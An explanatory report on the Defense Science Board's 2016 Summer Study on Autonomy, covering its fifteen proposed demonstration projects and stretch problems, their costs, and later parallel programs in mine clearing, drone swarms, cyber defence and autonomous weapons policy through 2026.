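# Demonstration projects proposed by the Defense Science Board's 2016 Summer Study on Autonomy

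## What did the study propose, and why small demonstrations?

The Defense Science Board's *Summer Study on Autonomy* (2016) is a report to the US Department of Defense on how the armed forces could make wider use of software that makes decisions. Eleven of its 26 recommendations concern how the department designs, tests, staffs and governs such systems. Ten describe demonstration projects, which are experiments or prototypes that the board believed could start immediately, ranging from clearing sea mines to running a warehouse. The remaining five are "stretch problems", harder goals that the board mostly wanted outside teams to pursue in repeated competitions for prize money.

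The Defense Science Board's members, outside experts who advised the Secretary of Defense, could recommend programs but not order or fund them. The Defense Department merged the board into a new body in 2026. The panel for this study included retired generals and admirals, university researchers, defence contractors, and staff of Google, Amazon and IBM. Frank Kendall, the under secretary in charge of buying weapons, ordered the study in November 2014, and Ruth David and Paul Nielsen chaired it. They stopped gathering information in August 2015 and signed the final report in June 2016. The department released it that August, so its information about the technology was already a year old.

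The Defense Science Board's earlier report on the subject, *The Role of Autonomy in Department of Defense (DoD) Systems* (2012), had argued that autonomous systems were valuable more for extending what people can do than for replacing them. By 2016 the board was worried about pace, because commercial companies were moving faster than the department and adversaries could buy what those companies made.

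### What counts as autonomy, and when it helps

The Defense Science Board defined autonomy as delegating a decision to software, which may then act within set limits. Automated software follows fixed rules without deviation, while autonomous software develops possible courses of action and chooses among them, using information about the world, itself and the situation. An unmanned vehicle is not necessarily autonomous. When the board wrote, the Defense Department had more than 11,000 unmanned aircraft, 40 percent of all its aircraft, but people operated the vast majority of its unmanned systems by remote control. The board's definition covered planning and advisory software ("autonomy at rest") as well as robots and vehicles ("autonomy in motion"), so its proposed projects include both a supply-planning tool and undersea vehicles.

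It held that delegation pays off most under six conditions:

- Decisions must come quickly, as in cyber operations and missile defence.
- Data arrive in great volume or in many different forms, as in intelligence analysis.
- Communication links are poor or intermittent, as they are under water or under jamming.
- The action is complex to coordinate, as in an air operations centre.
- The mission is dangerous, for example cleaning up after a chemical or nuclear attack.
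- The mission has to go on for longer than people can keep it up, as with constant surveillance.

The board looked at four areas of military work (battlefield awareness, protection, the use of force, and logistics), compared candidate projects against the six conditions, and chose ten that together covered the range. The ten are a sample, and the board said that other demonstrations might bring the same or additional benefits.

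### Trust and trustworthiness

The Defense Science Board used "trustworthiness" to mean a machine's competence, reliability and integrity, which engineers have to build in. The machine also has to show its users, while it runs, whether it is still working within the range of conditions it can handle. Trust is what people place in the machine, starting with the commander who decides to send it on a mission and extending to testers, lawmakers and the public. The board wanted trust to match what the system can do, which it called calibration, because people will misuse a poor system they trust too much and won't use a good one they distrust.

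Several things make that hard. A machine may sense and reason differently from its human teammates, and it may not detect that it has left the conditions it was designed for. The people and the machine may also be working toward different goals. The board traced many of the automation-related airliner accidents of the 1990s to such conflicts. For example, a crew might be trying to stay on the approach path while the flight computer was aborting the landing. Software that learns makes the problem harder still because it keeps changing after testers have approved it. The board concluded that nobody can test such software exhaustively and that testing has to continue as long as the system is in service.

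Commercial experience solves only part of the problem. A company can arrange its warehouse to suit the robots, leave difficult cases to people, and expect that, outside cyberspace, no clever opponent is trying to defeat the system. A military unit often has none of these advantages. The department could therefore adopt commercial technology, but it would have to build trust in that technology with its own operators and under its own conditions.

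### Why the board kept the projects small

The first reason for small demonstrations was the budget, which David and Nielsen cited in their covering memo for choosing not to recommend major new programs. They aimed instead at "operational pull", which means demand for a technology from the forces that would use it, as opposed to a push from its developers. The study judged that much of the technology already existed, but that the department lacked units that asked for it and offices that knew how to buy and test it. A prototype that a unit can try in an exercise is a cheap way to create that demand.

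The second reason, which matters more for judging what came later, is that the Defense Science Board meant each project to pilot its eleven department-wide reforms. Under those reforms, engineers would build software in modules that they could upgrade without retesting the whole system. Testers would evaluate a system throughout its life and include cyber attacks in their tests. The services would create career tracks for specialists in autonomy and temporarily post some of them to private companies. A committee of senior officials would oversee the field, and a separate community would study how to counter an adversary's autonomous systems.

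The board recommended logistics as a pilot for new methods of testing learning software, because experts can readily judge whether a supply plan is good. Testers could then apply the lessons to systems whose performance is harder to score.

The board called action on the reforms "of far greater importance" than any single program of record, the department's term for an acquisition program with its own approved budget line. It also said the demonstrations would deliver their full value only if the department ran them together with the reforms.

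The board gave each demonstration project a lead organisation and an estimated cost, but it identified no budget for any of them. It left the proposed committee of senior officials, itself one of the eleven reforms, to make sure that money was available for near-term demonstrations. If the Deputy Secretary never created the committee, each project would have to compete for money inside the agency the board had named to lead it.

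### The fifteen proposals and their cost

The table lists all fifteen proposals with the board's estimates. Recommendations 12 to 21 are the demonstration projects, and 22 to 26 are the stretch problems. In the table, DARPA stands for the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency, the US military's agency for high-risk research.

| No. | Proposal | Lead body | Estimated cost | Duration |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
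| 12 | Software agents for early warning of cyber attacks | National Security Agency, with DARPA and the intelligence agencies' research arm | $50 million | 3 years |
| 13 | Onboard processing of sensor data | DARPA, with Air Force laboratories | $80 million | 3 years |
| 14 | Rapid intelligence from seized phones and computers | Defense Intelligence Agency and Special Operations Command | $20–30 million | 2–3 years |
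| 15 | Dynamic management of the radio spectrum | Army, Air Force and Navy technical centres; DARPA | $400 million; $180 million | 5 years; 3 years |
| 16 | Unmanned undersea vehicles for clearing sea mines | Navy program office for Littoral Combat Ships, with the Office of Naval Research | $60 million a year | 3 years |
| 17 | Automated response to cyber attacks | US Cyber Command | $50 million a year | 2–3 years |
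| 18 | Large undersea vehicles that release smaller ones, for offensive mining | Navy and DARPA | $60 million | 3 years |
| 19 | Teams of unmanned aircraft for small ground units | Marine Corps, DARPA, Office of Naval Research and a research centre | $40 million | 3 years |
| 20 | Predictive logistics and adaptive planning | Naval Supply Systems Command | $10 million | 2 years |
| 21 | Adaptive logistics for rapid deployment | Army Combined Arms Support Command and partner units | $30 million | 3 years |
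| 22 | Early warning of social movements abroad | DARPA | About $75 million | 4 years |
| 23 | Annual "swarm games" | Army acquisition office | $25 million a year | No end date |
| 24 | Detecting intrusions on the Internet of Things | DARPA | $80 million | 5 years |
| 25 | Military vehicles that recover from cyber attack | DARPA | $60 million | 6 years |
| 26 | Autonomous planning of air operations | Air Force Research Laboratory | $25 million a year | Until the goal is met |

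The board did not publish a total, but the ten demonstration projects add up to between $1.15 billion and $1.21 billion, depending on two projects with flexible costs or lengths. The radio spectrum project accounts for $580 million, about half, and seven of the other nine cost $80 million or less each. If all ten had started together and spent evenly, the first year would have cost roughly $350 million, compared with the almost $3 billion the department was spending on unmanned aircraft in 2016. Selinger (2016), in *Defense Science Board Calls For Faster Adoption Of Autonomy*, called the projects "relatively small", which is fair for all of them except the spectrum project.

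The figures are rough estimates in round numbers, without itemised budgets, and they do not always match the schedules given with them. For example, the mine-clearing estimate covers three years, but the board expected to hand the equipment to the fleet after four.

Two of the best-known ideas in the report, massive drone swarms and automated air planning, were stretch problems and are not among the ten demonstration projects. The drone swarms are easy to mistake for one of the ten because the board also used the word "swarm" once for the group of ten or more aircraft in Recommendation 19. For the swarm games, the board envisioned hundreds or thousands of simple machines with little communication among them.

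The board described a stretch problem as "hard-but-not-too-hard" and modeled the idea on the DARPA Grand Challenges, the desert and city races that set off much of the later investment in driverless cars. It expected early failures. Unlike the others, the air planning problem resembled an ordinary contract, with rival teams of companies working toward successive deadlines. The three stretch problems with a fixed length would cost $215 million in total. The swarm games and air planning would together add $50 million a year for as long as they ran.

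### Reception and the Third Offset

Kendall, who had ordered the study, backed its theme. Inside Defense (2016) dated his covering memo to 1 August, and a second Inside Defense (2016) article quoted him as calling the use of autonomy "critical to our maintaining a decisive edge". This general endorsement of autonomy did not commit him to funding any of the ten projects.

Outside commentary was favourable but not always accurate. The Council on Foreign Relations recommended the study and said it made no specific recommendations on fully autonomous lethal systems for offensive operations. That is hard to reconcile with Recommendation 18, which proposed an experiment with a minefield of "autonomous lethal UUVs" (unmanned undersea vehicles), though with dummy charges. Department policy did not forbid such weapons, but a 2012 directive required a much stricter review before anyone developed them.

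In *Autonomous Military Technology at a "Tipping Point"*, the Federation of American Scientists observed that the board had not considered catastrophic failures in any depth, then quoted the board's requirement that people be able to tell whether a deployed system is working reliably and act if it is not. Both points are accurate. The board treated failure as a problem of engineering and testing. It wrote about "high-regret" outcomes, wanted independent teams to attack every design at every stage, wanted operators to be able to correct or stop a machine, and warned that an enemy could deliberately mis-train a system that learns. But it did not trace a serious failure of any of its own proposed systems from cause to damage. It treated prominent scientists' warnings about autonomous weapons mainly as a threat to public acceptance, to be met with openness about safety measures.

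The study's most important reader was Robert Work, Deputy Secretary of Defense from 2014 to 2017. His "Third Offset" was a strategy for using new technology to cancel out Chinese and Russian military gains. The name refers to two earlier efforts to offset larger Soviet forces, with nuclear weapons in the 1950s and with precision weapons and stealth from the 1970s. Work publicly cited the study as a basis for the strategy months before the study was published. *A History of the Third Offset, 2014–2018* (Gentile, Shurkin and colleagues, 2021), a RAND Corporation report, says the study "indelibly shaped" his thinking and convinced him that autonomy would be a key component of the strategy, perhaps the key one.

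They place this influence in a passage about June to November 2014, but Kendall did not order the study until that November, the month Defense Secretary Chuck Hagel announced the initiative. Work had already co-written a paper on "war in the robotic age" in January 2014, and he briefed the board's panel in March 2015. The study more likely strengthened and refined a view he already held.

It is unclear whether his support brought the projects any money. Gentile and colleagues describe three "pathfinder" projects that Work chose to show the promise of the strategy: artificial intelligence for spotting North Korean missiles in satellite images, a centre for coordinating space operations, and Project Maven, which applied machine learning to drone footage. They do not connect any of the three to the Summer Study. Two offices also pursued quick results under the strategy: the Strategic Capabilities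 Office, which found new uses for existing weapons, and the Defense Innovation Unit, which bought from Silicon Valley. Gentile and colleagues do not name any of the board's projects among these offices' work.

Their account does support the board's preference for small demonstrations. Raj Shah, who ran the innovation unit, told them that the Pentagon would have rejected a multibillion-dollar proposal without considering it, whereas small successes built a case for doing business differently. Shah also had a rule, missing from the board's list, that his unit would sign a contract only when a military customer put up its own money. The unit's view was that a need nobody would pay for was not a real priority.

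A later program counts as a documented follow-on only if a source explicitly links it to the Summer Study. A program with the same aim but no such link is a parallel program. Based on the RAND history, Project Maven is at most a parallel program. Proposals for which neither kind was found are marked "no successor found". Classified successors may still exist, which is a real possibility for proposals led by the National Security Agency or Cyber Command.

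A later program with similar aims did not necessarily result from the study. The board chose ideas that were close to ready, and several built on work already under way. For example, the board acknowledged that the Navy was already exploring parts of the mine-clearing proposal. Some of these efforts would probably have continued without the study.

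## What became of the undersea and swarm proposals?

Four of the fifteen proposals involve groups of unmanned machines at sea or in the air. One would have cleared sea mines, one would have laid them, one would have given small ground units their own aircraft, and the fourth was the yearly swarm contest. Mine clearance has by far the best-documented later history, because Pentagon testers reported on the Navy's equipment for years and then a war in 2026 created an urgent need for it.

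### Clearing mines from outside the minefield

In 2016 the Navy's newer way of clearing mines took three trips. An unmanned undersea vehicle called the Mk 18 Mod 2 searched an area, and operators checked its data for objects that might be mines. Finding and identifying the mines took two trips. On the third, a crew entered the minefield and steered a wire-guided disposal vehicle to each mine to destroy it. The Navy's older minesweeping ships could do the whole job themselves, but each one took a crew of more than 80 into the minefield.

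The Defense Science Board wanted to reduce this to one trip, with everyone outside the minefield. A single unmanned boat, or a large undersea vehicle, would carry both the search vehicle and the disposal vehicle. The search vehicle's software would recognise likely mines and ask a distant operator to confirm each one. The disposal vehicle would find the mine again by itself, but an operator would still decide whether to blow it up. This is a modest kind of autonomy, limited to searching and steering.

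The board put the cost at $60 million a year for three years, or $180 million in total. Inside Defense reported a three-year, $60 million evaluation, which looks like a misreading because the board recommended $60 million "per year". Fleet operators would work with the developers throughout, and after four years the equipment would go to the 5th Fleet, which covers the Persian Gulf.

### The Navy's mine-clearing package

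The board wanted to put the office that ran the Littoral Combat Ship program in charge, but that office already had its own mine-clearing program. The Littoral Combat Ship is a small warship for coastal waters, and the Navy can equip one version of it with a "mine countermeasures mission package". The package includes a crewed helicopter that carries one system for detecting mines and another for destroying them. It also includes an unmanned boat that tows either a sonar or a device that sets off mines with sound and magnetism. The ship stays outside the minefield.

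This parallel program has the same aim as the board's proposal but is older. The Pentagon's independent test office, DOT&E, was already reviewing it in fiscal 2015 and found that the Navy had not yet shown the package to be effective. DOT&E's fiscal 2025 report, *Littoral Combat Ship (LCS)*, does not mention the Summer Study.

The package's test record is thin because the Navy skipped much of the testing. In fiscal 2016 it sent the two helicopter systems to the fleet without the usual operational test, although DOT&E had found them unreliable. In the public version of its 2016 report, quoted by Military Times (2026), DOT&E found that the mine-destroying system could not deal with most of the mines the Navy expected to face. In 2018 the Pentagon's Inspector General concluded that the Navy had improperly declared three of the package's systems ready for initial use, according to Defense Daily's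 *DoD IG*. In 2022 DOT&E judged the unmanned boat's minesweeping system unsuitable for operations because it was available only 29 percent of the time.

The Navy nevertheless declared the whole package ready for initial use in fiscal 2023. It ran no operational tests of the package in fiscal 2024, according to DOT&E, or in fiscal 2025. In June 2025 the Secretary of the Navy certified that the package, together with the Navy's other mine-clearing units, could replace the old minesweepers in the Middle East. The Navy retired the four minesweepers based in Bahrain that year and sent three Littoral Combat Ships to the region. The board had hoped to hand its equipment to the same fleet about five years earlier.

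DOT&E then reported in March 2026 that it could not determine whether the package works. The Navy had supplied insufficient data on the two helicopter systems, and the program office did not intend to run the evaluations needed to complete the test. The package may still work well, but the situation DOT&E described is almost the opposite of what the board asked for, which was testing throughout a system's life, with operators involved from the start.

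Experts disagree about the package. Ethan Connell, who studies mine warfare at George Mason University, told Military Times that in trials in clear water off California the equipment both missed mines and reported mines that weren't there, and that it needs nearly six hours of preparation before a mission. Sam Howard, a retired captain who commanded a minesweeper, accepted that the point was to keep sailors out of the minefield but thought the automation was still less effective than crewed ships. Mike Sparks, another retired minesweeper commander, was once a critic but now expects the package to succeed. He recalled that people had doubted the old minesweepers too. The head of the Navy, Admiral Daryl Caudle, called it "a very good package", according to Navy Times (2026).

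The most important missing piece for the board's idea is Barracuda, a mine-destroying system that the unmanned boat would carry. It would bring the package much closer to the board's design, in which an unmanned craft delivers the weapon that destroys the mine. The Navy was still developing Barracuda as of DOT&E's fiscal 2025 report, nearly ten years after the study.

### The Strait of Hormuz, 2026

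Iran laid mines in the Strait of Hormuz in the spring of 2026, during its war with the United States and Israel. The US military announced in April that it was starting to clear them, and in late August Admiral Brad Cooper, the commander of US forces in the region, said the shipping routes were clear. Navy divers and SEALs led the work, according to *Navy has cleared mines from the Strait of Hormuz, CENTCOM says* (Slayton, 2026). Cooper did not say how many mines they had removed, and it was unclear whether any remained outside the two main routes.

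People therefore still went into the minefield with help from machines, which is close to the division of labour the board had wanted to end. The Jerusalem Post's *US Navy SEALS conducted covert four-month mission to clear Strait of Hormuz* (2026), summarising Financial Times reporting, describes small teams of divers in inflatable boats, with unmanned boats and submersibles searching for objects. A retired Navy captain explained that a diver usually then has to swim to the mine and place a charge on it.

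The operation provides little evidence of how well the Navy's package works, because the ships that carry it seem to have been elsewhere. According to the same summary, all three have been in the Indian and Pacific Oceans since at least early June. In March, before the clearance began, Military Times reported that one was in the Indian Ocean and two were in Singapore. The Navy may have kept them away because it doubted the equipment, because the strait was under attack, or because it needed the ships for something else.

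The Navy has bought many more mine-searching vehicles. In November 2026 it ordered 82 Lionfish, a small undersea vehicle, adding to the 50 it already had, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US Navy orders more underwater drones as Iran attacks on Hormuz intensify*. It also has close to 90 of the Mk 18 Mod 2, the vehicle the board had suggested upgrading. Most of these figures come from HII, which makes both vehicles. So unmanned searching has become routine, but destroying mines by remote supervision, the step that would take people out of the minefield, has lagged behind.

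### The armed minefield

Project 7 would have used undersea vehicles to lay a minefield. A very large unmanned vehicle would travel to a distant area and release smaller armed ones, which would wait there and attack enemy ships they recognised. The purpose was to close a harbour or strait without risking a crew or an expensive submarine. The Defense Science Board presented this as one use for a large vehicle carrying smaller ones, along with clearing mines, placing decoys and watching a narrow passage.

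The $60 million experiment would begin with unmanned boats on the surface, to check whether the machines could recognise ships and work together. If the results justified it, the experimenters would repeat the test under water, and in a final phase the large vehicle would deliver the others. All the explosives would be simulated. The board warned that existing commercial vehicles might not be capable enough, that a better alternative might not be ready in time, and that control under water would be hard. This section does not trace the large vehicle's later history, so it does not label Project 7 as a follow-on or a parallel program.

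This project is hard to reconcile with Micah Zenko's comment about fully autonomous lethal weapons in *The Pentagon Plans for Autonomous Systems*, written for the Council on Foreign Relations. The comment is defensible if it refers only to policy, since the board did not recommend allowing, banning or restricting such weapons. But the board proposed a minefield of them in Recommendation 18 and called the mining "offensive" in the project's title, so the comment is wrong if it refers to projects.

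Popular Science's *Pentagon Study Scrutinizes The Future Of Autonomous Robot War* came closer, identifying the minefield as the only recommendation that specifically addressed a machine making a deadly decision (though it miscounted the recommendations as 28). Other proposals also involved weapons. The aircraft in Project 8, for example, were eventually meant to carry out strikes, but the board required a working communication link for any use of lethal force. It set no such condition for the minefield. It expected a message to switch the field on, after which the machines would choose their own targets with limited outside control.

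### What Directive 3000.09 requires

Defense Department Directive 3000.09, issued in November 2012 and revised in January 2023, sets the rules for weapons like these. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by a human operator, and the board's minefield fits that definition. A weapon that attacks only targets a person has selected is "semi-autonomous".

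The central requirement is that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Someone must decide how, when, where and why to use the weapon, and judge that the use complies with the law of war. The weapon may then select its own targets without a person approving each attack, though people often assume that approval is required. The US government has described "appropriate" as a flexible term whose meaning depends on the weapon and the situation.

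The directive adds several practical requirements to this principle:

- **Testing.** The weapon has to work in realistic conditions, against an opponent who adapts. If it cannot finish an engagement within the limits its commander set, it has to stop or ask the operator. If the system changes, including by learning, testers have to evaluate it again.
- **Approval.** Under the 2023 version, three senior officials have to approve an autonomous weapon before formal development: the under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. There is a second approval before the weapon enters service, with the under secretary for acquisition in place of the one for research.
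- **Waivers.** The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need. Congress has since required the department to notify it of any waiver, and to report every year until the end of 2029 on the autonomous weapons it has approved and deployed.

It is not entirely clear how far the directive would have constrained Project 7. The directive exempts unarmed machines, so the experiment, with its simulated charges, could probably have gone ahead without the senior review. It also exempts mines. The board described its armed vehicles both as torpedoes and as "intelligent mines", and whether they needed the review might have depended on which term the lawyers accepted. A machine that moves and chases ships is very different from a traditional mine, which waits for a ship to pass over it, so calling the vehicles mines would have stretched the exemption considerably.

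### Aircraft for small ground units

Project 8 started from the complaint that small infantry units rarely got useful help from drones when they ran into unexpected trouble. The small drones they carried took two soldiers to launch, when the unit could least spare them. Larger drones had to be requested from higher headquarters and often arrived after the fight was over. Giving every small unit its own large drone would have cost too much and needed too many people.

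The Defense Science Board proposed keeping a shared group of 10 to 40 medium-sized aircraft in the air over a wide area, with different kinds for surveillance, relaying messages, jamming and strikes. A soldier would state an objective through a phone app or an earpiece, and the aircraft would divide the work among themselves without the soldier steering them. Most of the time saving would come from sending the soldier's request straight to the aircraft.

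The aircraft were supposed to keep working when the enemy jammed their communications, which is the main argument for making them autonomous. But the board also required communications when lethal force was a factor, so under heavy jamming the group could still watch and report but not strike. Losing strikes first seems sensible, but it means the proposal offered less firepower in a jammed battle than a quick reading suggests.

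The board proposed a small, $40 million experiment in which the Marine Corps and its partners would build a group of at least ten aircraft from commercial parts and try it in a Marine Corps training exercise in California or North Carolina. A harmless substitute would replace the strike weapon. As a test of workload, a team of no more than three people had to be able to recover, refuel and relaunch an aircraft in under 15 minutes. Meanwhile, the Marine Corps would hold a design competition for an affordable production aircraft, so that it would have one to buy if the exercise succeeded.

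### The swarm games

The swarm games were based on a different idea of what a group of robots should be. The board noticed that most of the department's "swarm" projects used small numbers of capable machines of different types, which exchanged a lot of information and made complicated joint decisions. It found this odd because such groups are the hardest to build, and because swarm enthusiasts usually admire insects, which work in nearly the opposite way. Fire ants, for example, build floating rafts out of their own bodies by following a few simple rules, with no ant in charge.

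The machines in a military swarm on this model would be nearly identical, and cheap enough that commanders could accept losing many of them. Jamming would do little harm, because the machines would hardly communicate. The group as a whole could also adapt to its surroundings, even though each machine followed fixed rules.

That last advantage is also the biggest problem, as the board acknowledged. A large group's behavior is hard to predict from the rules its members follow, so nobody could be sure beforehand whether the swarm's adaptations would help or harm the mission. This conflicts with the board's view that people must be able to observe, predict and correct a machine in order to trust it. The board imagined people controlling the swarm with little more than the command "go". A contest with simulated weapons was a reasonable way to study the problem, but the board did not explain how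 such a swarm could ever meet its standard for trust.

Each yearly contest would cost about $25 million. Some teams would use a swarm to attempt a mission, such as disrupting a fuel depot, and others would try to stop them. The two sides could have different machines and rules of engagement, as real opponents do. Prizes would go to the best attack, the best defence and the overall winner. Teams would first have to qualify in a simulation, and the live games would take place outdoors under constant jamming. The government would offer every team basic machines so that they could concentrate on software and tactics. Defence mattered as much as attack because an adversary could also buy cheap drones, and the board suspected that the best answer to a massive swarm might be another swarm.

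### Later swarm programs

DARPA's OFFSET program (Offensive Swarm-Enabled Tactics), which began in 2017, resembled Project 8 more than it did the swarm games. Its goal was to let small infantry units in cities direct up to 250 air and ground robots. After the final field experiment, in November 2021, the contractor Raytheon BBN reported that one person had directed 130 real machines and 30 simulated ones. DARPA brought in outside teams in short rounds to contribute tactics and software, but OFFSET was not a yearly contest between attackers and defenders.

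Deputy Secretary of Defense Kathleen Hicks announced the Replicator initiative in August 2023, promising several thousand cheap autonomous systems within 18 to 24 months. When the deadline arrived in August 2025, press accounts put deliveries in the hundreds. The department transferred the work that year to the new Defense Autonomous Warfare Group. Replicator was mainly an attempt to buy and field machines quickly, and thousands of machines delivered to different units would not have been a swarm in the board's sense.

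In December 2025 the department launched the Drone Dominance Program, with about $1 billion and a goal of hundreds of thousands of cheap attack drones by 2027. Companies compete in repeated trials in which troops fly the drones, and the winners receive orders. This format is closer to the board's contest, and orders may well attract companies more than prizes would. But the trials are meant to choose which drones to buy, whereas the board wanted to learn how a thousand simple machines behave together.

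Nothing in this history links OFFSET, Replicator or the Drone Dominance Program to the Summer Study, so this report provisionally treats them as parallel programs. OFFSET parallels Project 8, and the other two more loosely parallel the swarm games. Evidence that the Marine Corps had run the board's exercise, or that the Army had held the games, would change this classification.

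## What became of the cyber and radio spectrum proposals?

Four of the Defense Science Board's fifteen proposals were for software that could warn of cyberattacks, respond to them or recover from them faster than people can. They were meant to reduce the advantage attackers have because they choose when and where to strike, while each defender sees only a small part of what they are doing. A fifth proposal, the most expensive of the fifteen, dealt with congestion in the radio spectrum.

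### Warnings without secrets

Project 1 addressed delays in warning of attacks. When the National Security Agency learns of an attack from a classified source, it often can't warn others in time because the warning could expose the source. Private companies hold much of the other useful data, and the board found that the department frequently missed openly available data.

The board wanted software that could use public sources to reach the same conclusion as secret intelligence. For example, a secret intercept might show that a foreign group is preparing an attack from a particular internet address. The software would search for that address in open sources, such as security companies' reports. It would also send dummy queries, so that nobody watching the searches could tell which one mattered. If the open sources showed suspicious activity at that address, the software would produce a warning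 based only on them. Contractors, allies and private companies could then receive the warning without learning about the intercept.

This works only if the attackers have left some public trace, and the most careful ones may leave none. An adversary could also infer the source from the timing of the warnings, for example if they kept appearing soon after its private discussions. The board explained how to hide the search but did not discuss that risk.

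The study estimated that a working prototype would cost $50 million over three years. Its first users would be defence contractors and the agency that runs the Defense Department's networks. Any successor may be classified, so it is unclear whether anyone built the prototype.

### Responding during an attack

Under Project 6, US Cyber Command, which runs the military's operations on computer networks, would have built software that could respond to an attack in progress as well as warn of it. The usual response to a break-in was to call in experts to clean up afterwards, which the board thought left the initiative with the attacker.

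The system would work in four steps. In a hypothetical attack, a flood of traffic blocks a naval supply website, and much of it comes from a hijacked server at a small foreign university.

1. Sensors detect the flood and trace part of it to the university. The board wanted sensors on the department's own networks, on third parties' systems that attackers were using, and on the attackers' systems.
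2. Software generates possible responses, such as blocking the traffic before it reaches the website or disabling the malicious program on the university's server.
3. The software checks each response against laws, policies and rules of engagement, which lawyers have helped to put into machine-readable form. Blocking the traffic passes. Disabling the program fails, because nobody has permission to enter the university's computer.
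4. The software blocks the traffic immediately. If every response had broken a rule, it would have reported which rule, then looked for a workaround or requested a waiver.

The waiver is the weak point because it needs a person's decision, and the response is automated precisely because attacks move faster than people can decide. The board accepted that an answer might come too late for the current attack and help only with the next one. The legal check would also be easier to write as software for some rules, such as a list of forbidden networks, than for others, such as a rule against excessive harm to bystanders, which calls for judgment.

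The university's server shows why it is difficult to act on hijacked computers that belong to third parties. The university has done nothing wrong and may not know about the hijacking. Software that enters the server to remove the malicious program might crash something the university depends on, or might have identified the wrong machine. The server is also in another country. The board acknowledged technical, operational and policy problems with acting on such computers but did not propose a rule for when the department could do it.

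The board nevertheless wanted a limited demonstration within one year and full capability within three, at $50 million a year for two to three years. That plan was ambitious, but Cyber Command could have built on an existing system called Tutelage, which already inspected more than three million packets of data per second on the department's unclassified network. The board credited Tutelage with stopping hundreds of millions of attacks in five years.

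DARPA took up the third-party problem in 2017 with *Harnessing Autonomy for Countering Cyber-adversary Systems (HACCS)*, a call for research proposals. It sought software agents that could find and neutralise botnets, which are large groups of hijacked devices, even when the devices' owners did not know about the infection. DARPA considered existing methods of active defence too imprecise and unpredictable, so it planned to measure how accurately the agents identified infected networks and how often they disrupted the devices they were trying to clean. The work was to last four years, in three 16-month phases. DARPA's later web page on the program marks it as complete but gives no results and does not mention the Summer Study. HACCS is therefore a parallel program, and the closest one to the hardest part of Project 6.

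### Cyber Command and AI in 2026

Cyber Command requested $5 million for an effort called "AI for Cyber Operations" in fiscal 2026 and $138 million in fiscal 2027, as Matishak (2026) reported in *Cyber Command turns to veteran of intelligence agencies for top AI role*. The second request is nearly three times the yearly cost of Project 6. The budget documents describe a very similar purpose, which is to process large amounts of data, identify malicious activity and respond faster than human operators could alone.

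The most detailed public accounts concern the Army's part of the command. Lawrence (2026), in *ARCYBER expanding use of AI agents for network operations*, reported that an Army task force had "mapped out" an entire cyber protection team of AI agents, including network analysts. That team was still a plan, but agents already do some specialised cyber work under human supervision, according to TechRadar's *US Army trains AI agents for cyber missions* (2026), and commanders decide which risks to leave to machines. The general in charge said in October that the Army was constantly refining this oversight, as Ceder (2026) reported in *US Army Cyber Command charts course for human-AI equilibrium*.

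This program parallels Project 6 but divides the work between people and software differently. The board wanted software to act by itself when a response was within the rules and to involve people otherwise. The Army describes agents as members of a team under human supervision. Documents obtained by Biddle (2026) for *The Army Wants to Sic AI Agents on Its Enemies* show that the military is also trying to deploy autonomous agents to hack adversaries. Project 6 was meant for defence, although some of the responses the board imagined would have reached into an attacker's systems.

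The department has also tried to connect its scattered tools, as Project 6 would have required. It developed the Joint Cyber Warfighting Architecture, a platform of programs, tools and sensors, to coordinate its cyber capabilities. The Defense Science Board's *Future Cyber Warfighting Capabilities of the Department of Defense* (2024) examined how well that platform worked.

### Hijacked devices and damaged vehicles

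Two of the stretch problems dealt with machines that people do not usually think of as computers. Recommendation 24 concerned the "Internet of Things", meaning thermostats, cameras, cars and other everyday objects with a network connection. The board cited a Hewlett-Packard study that found exploitable weaknesses in 70 percent of the most common devices. Owners can rarely inspect or reconfigure these devices, and no defender could check billions of them individually.

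The Defense Science Board proposed looking for large attacks in bulk network traffic. One thermostat contacting an unfamiliar address is weak evidence of an attack, but if fifty thousand contact the same address within a minute, someone has probably taken control of them. Software can detect this pattern without access to any single thermostat. Internet providers already found botnets in similar ways, so the board had some reason to think the idea would work. The method reveals widespread attacks but may miss a break-in at one important device.

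The proposal called for DARPA to run a series of contests. Teams would first use many sensors to look for an obvious attack, then fewer sensors to look for quieter ones. HACCS partly resembles this proposal, because it also had to recognise infected networks from their traffic. But DARPA ran it through research contracts rather than contests, and its agents were also supposed to remove the infection.

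Recommendation 25 was for military vehicles that could keep working after a successful cyber attack. In 2011 malware had infected the ground control stations of Predator and Reaper drones at an Air Force base in Nevada, and was very hard to remove. The best defences for ordinary networks depend on powerful computers and constant communication, which a vehicle being jammed may not have.

The board distinguished robustness, the ability to resist an attack, from resilience, the ability to recover from one or carry on through it. A resilient vehicle doesn't have to understand or defeat the attack. For example, if an attacker corrupted both the navigation software and the cabin heating in a driverless supply truck, the truck would detect the changes, determine that it needs navigation for this mission, and restore that software from a clean copy. It could turn the heating off. The difficult part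 is correctly identifying which systems have been corrupted, since the attacker may have tampered with the components that check them. The board suggested a separate add-on module that would check the vehicle from outside and store the clean copies.

DARPA would run a yearly contest for such vehicles. Teams would need limited access to the inner workings of military vehicles, and a test range where others were allowed to attack them.

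Prizes for defenders in both contests would be ten times as large as those for attackers. The board reasoned that attacking is inherently easier, so equal prizes would draw talent to the side that needed less encouragement. Smaller prizes for attackers would still reward people who revealed new weaknesses. The board set no such ratio for the swarm games.

### Contests in repairing software

DARPA's best-known cyber contests focused on finding and repairing software flaws, which prevents some future attacks. Project 6 was meant to stop attacks that had already begun. Repairing flaws does not do that, nor does it help a vehicle recover from an attack.

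The Cyber Grand Challenge came first. More than 100 teams entered, and seven reached the final on 4 August 2016, where their systems competed without human help for nearly twelve hours on a specially built, isolated network, according to DARPA's *Cyber Grand Challenge*. Audited results from DARPA (2016) confirmed that Mayhem, built by the Pittsburgh company ForAllSecure, had won. Prizes totaled nearly $4 million.

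This contest did include some live defence. Each system received the same set of programs, searched them for flaws, repaired its own copies and tried to exploit flaws in its opponents' copies. It could also write network rules to block incoming attacks. A system's score for each program was the product of three measures: how well its own copy still ran, how secure that copy was, and how well the system had exposed flaws in its opponents' copies.

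*Quantifiable & Comparable Evaluations of Cyber Defensive Capabilities* (2019) cites one competitor's simulation in which an entry that did nothing would have finished third under the scoring system. This is probably because repairs can slow or break a program, so a system that repaired too readily could lose more than it gained. Operators of real networks face the same trade-off when they decide whether to install a patch, and an automated responder would too.

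The Cyber Grand Challenge loosely parallels Project 6, but it did not result from the Summer Study. DARPA had been working toward it for three years, and the board took ideas from it, including small grants to promising teams before each round.
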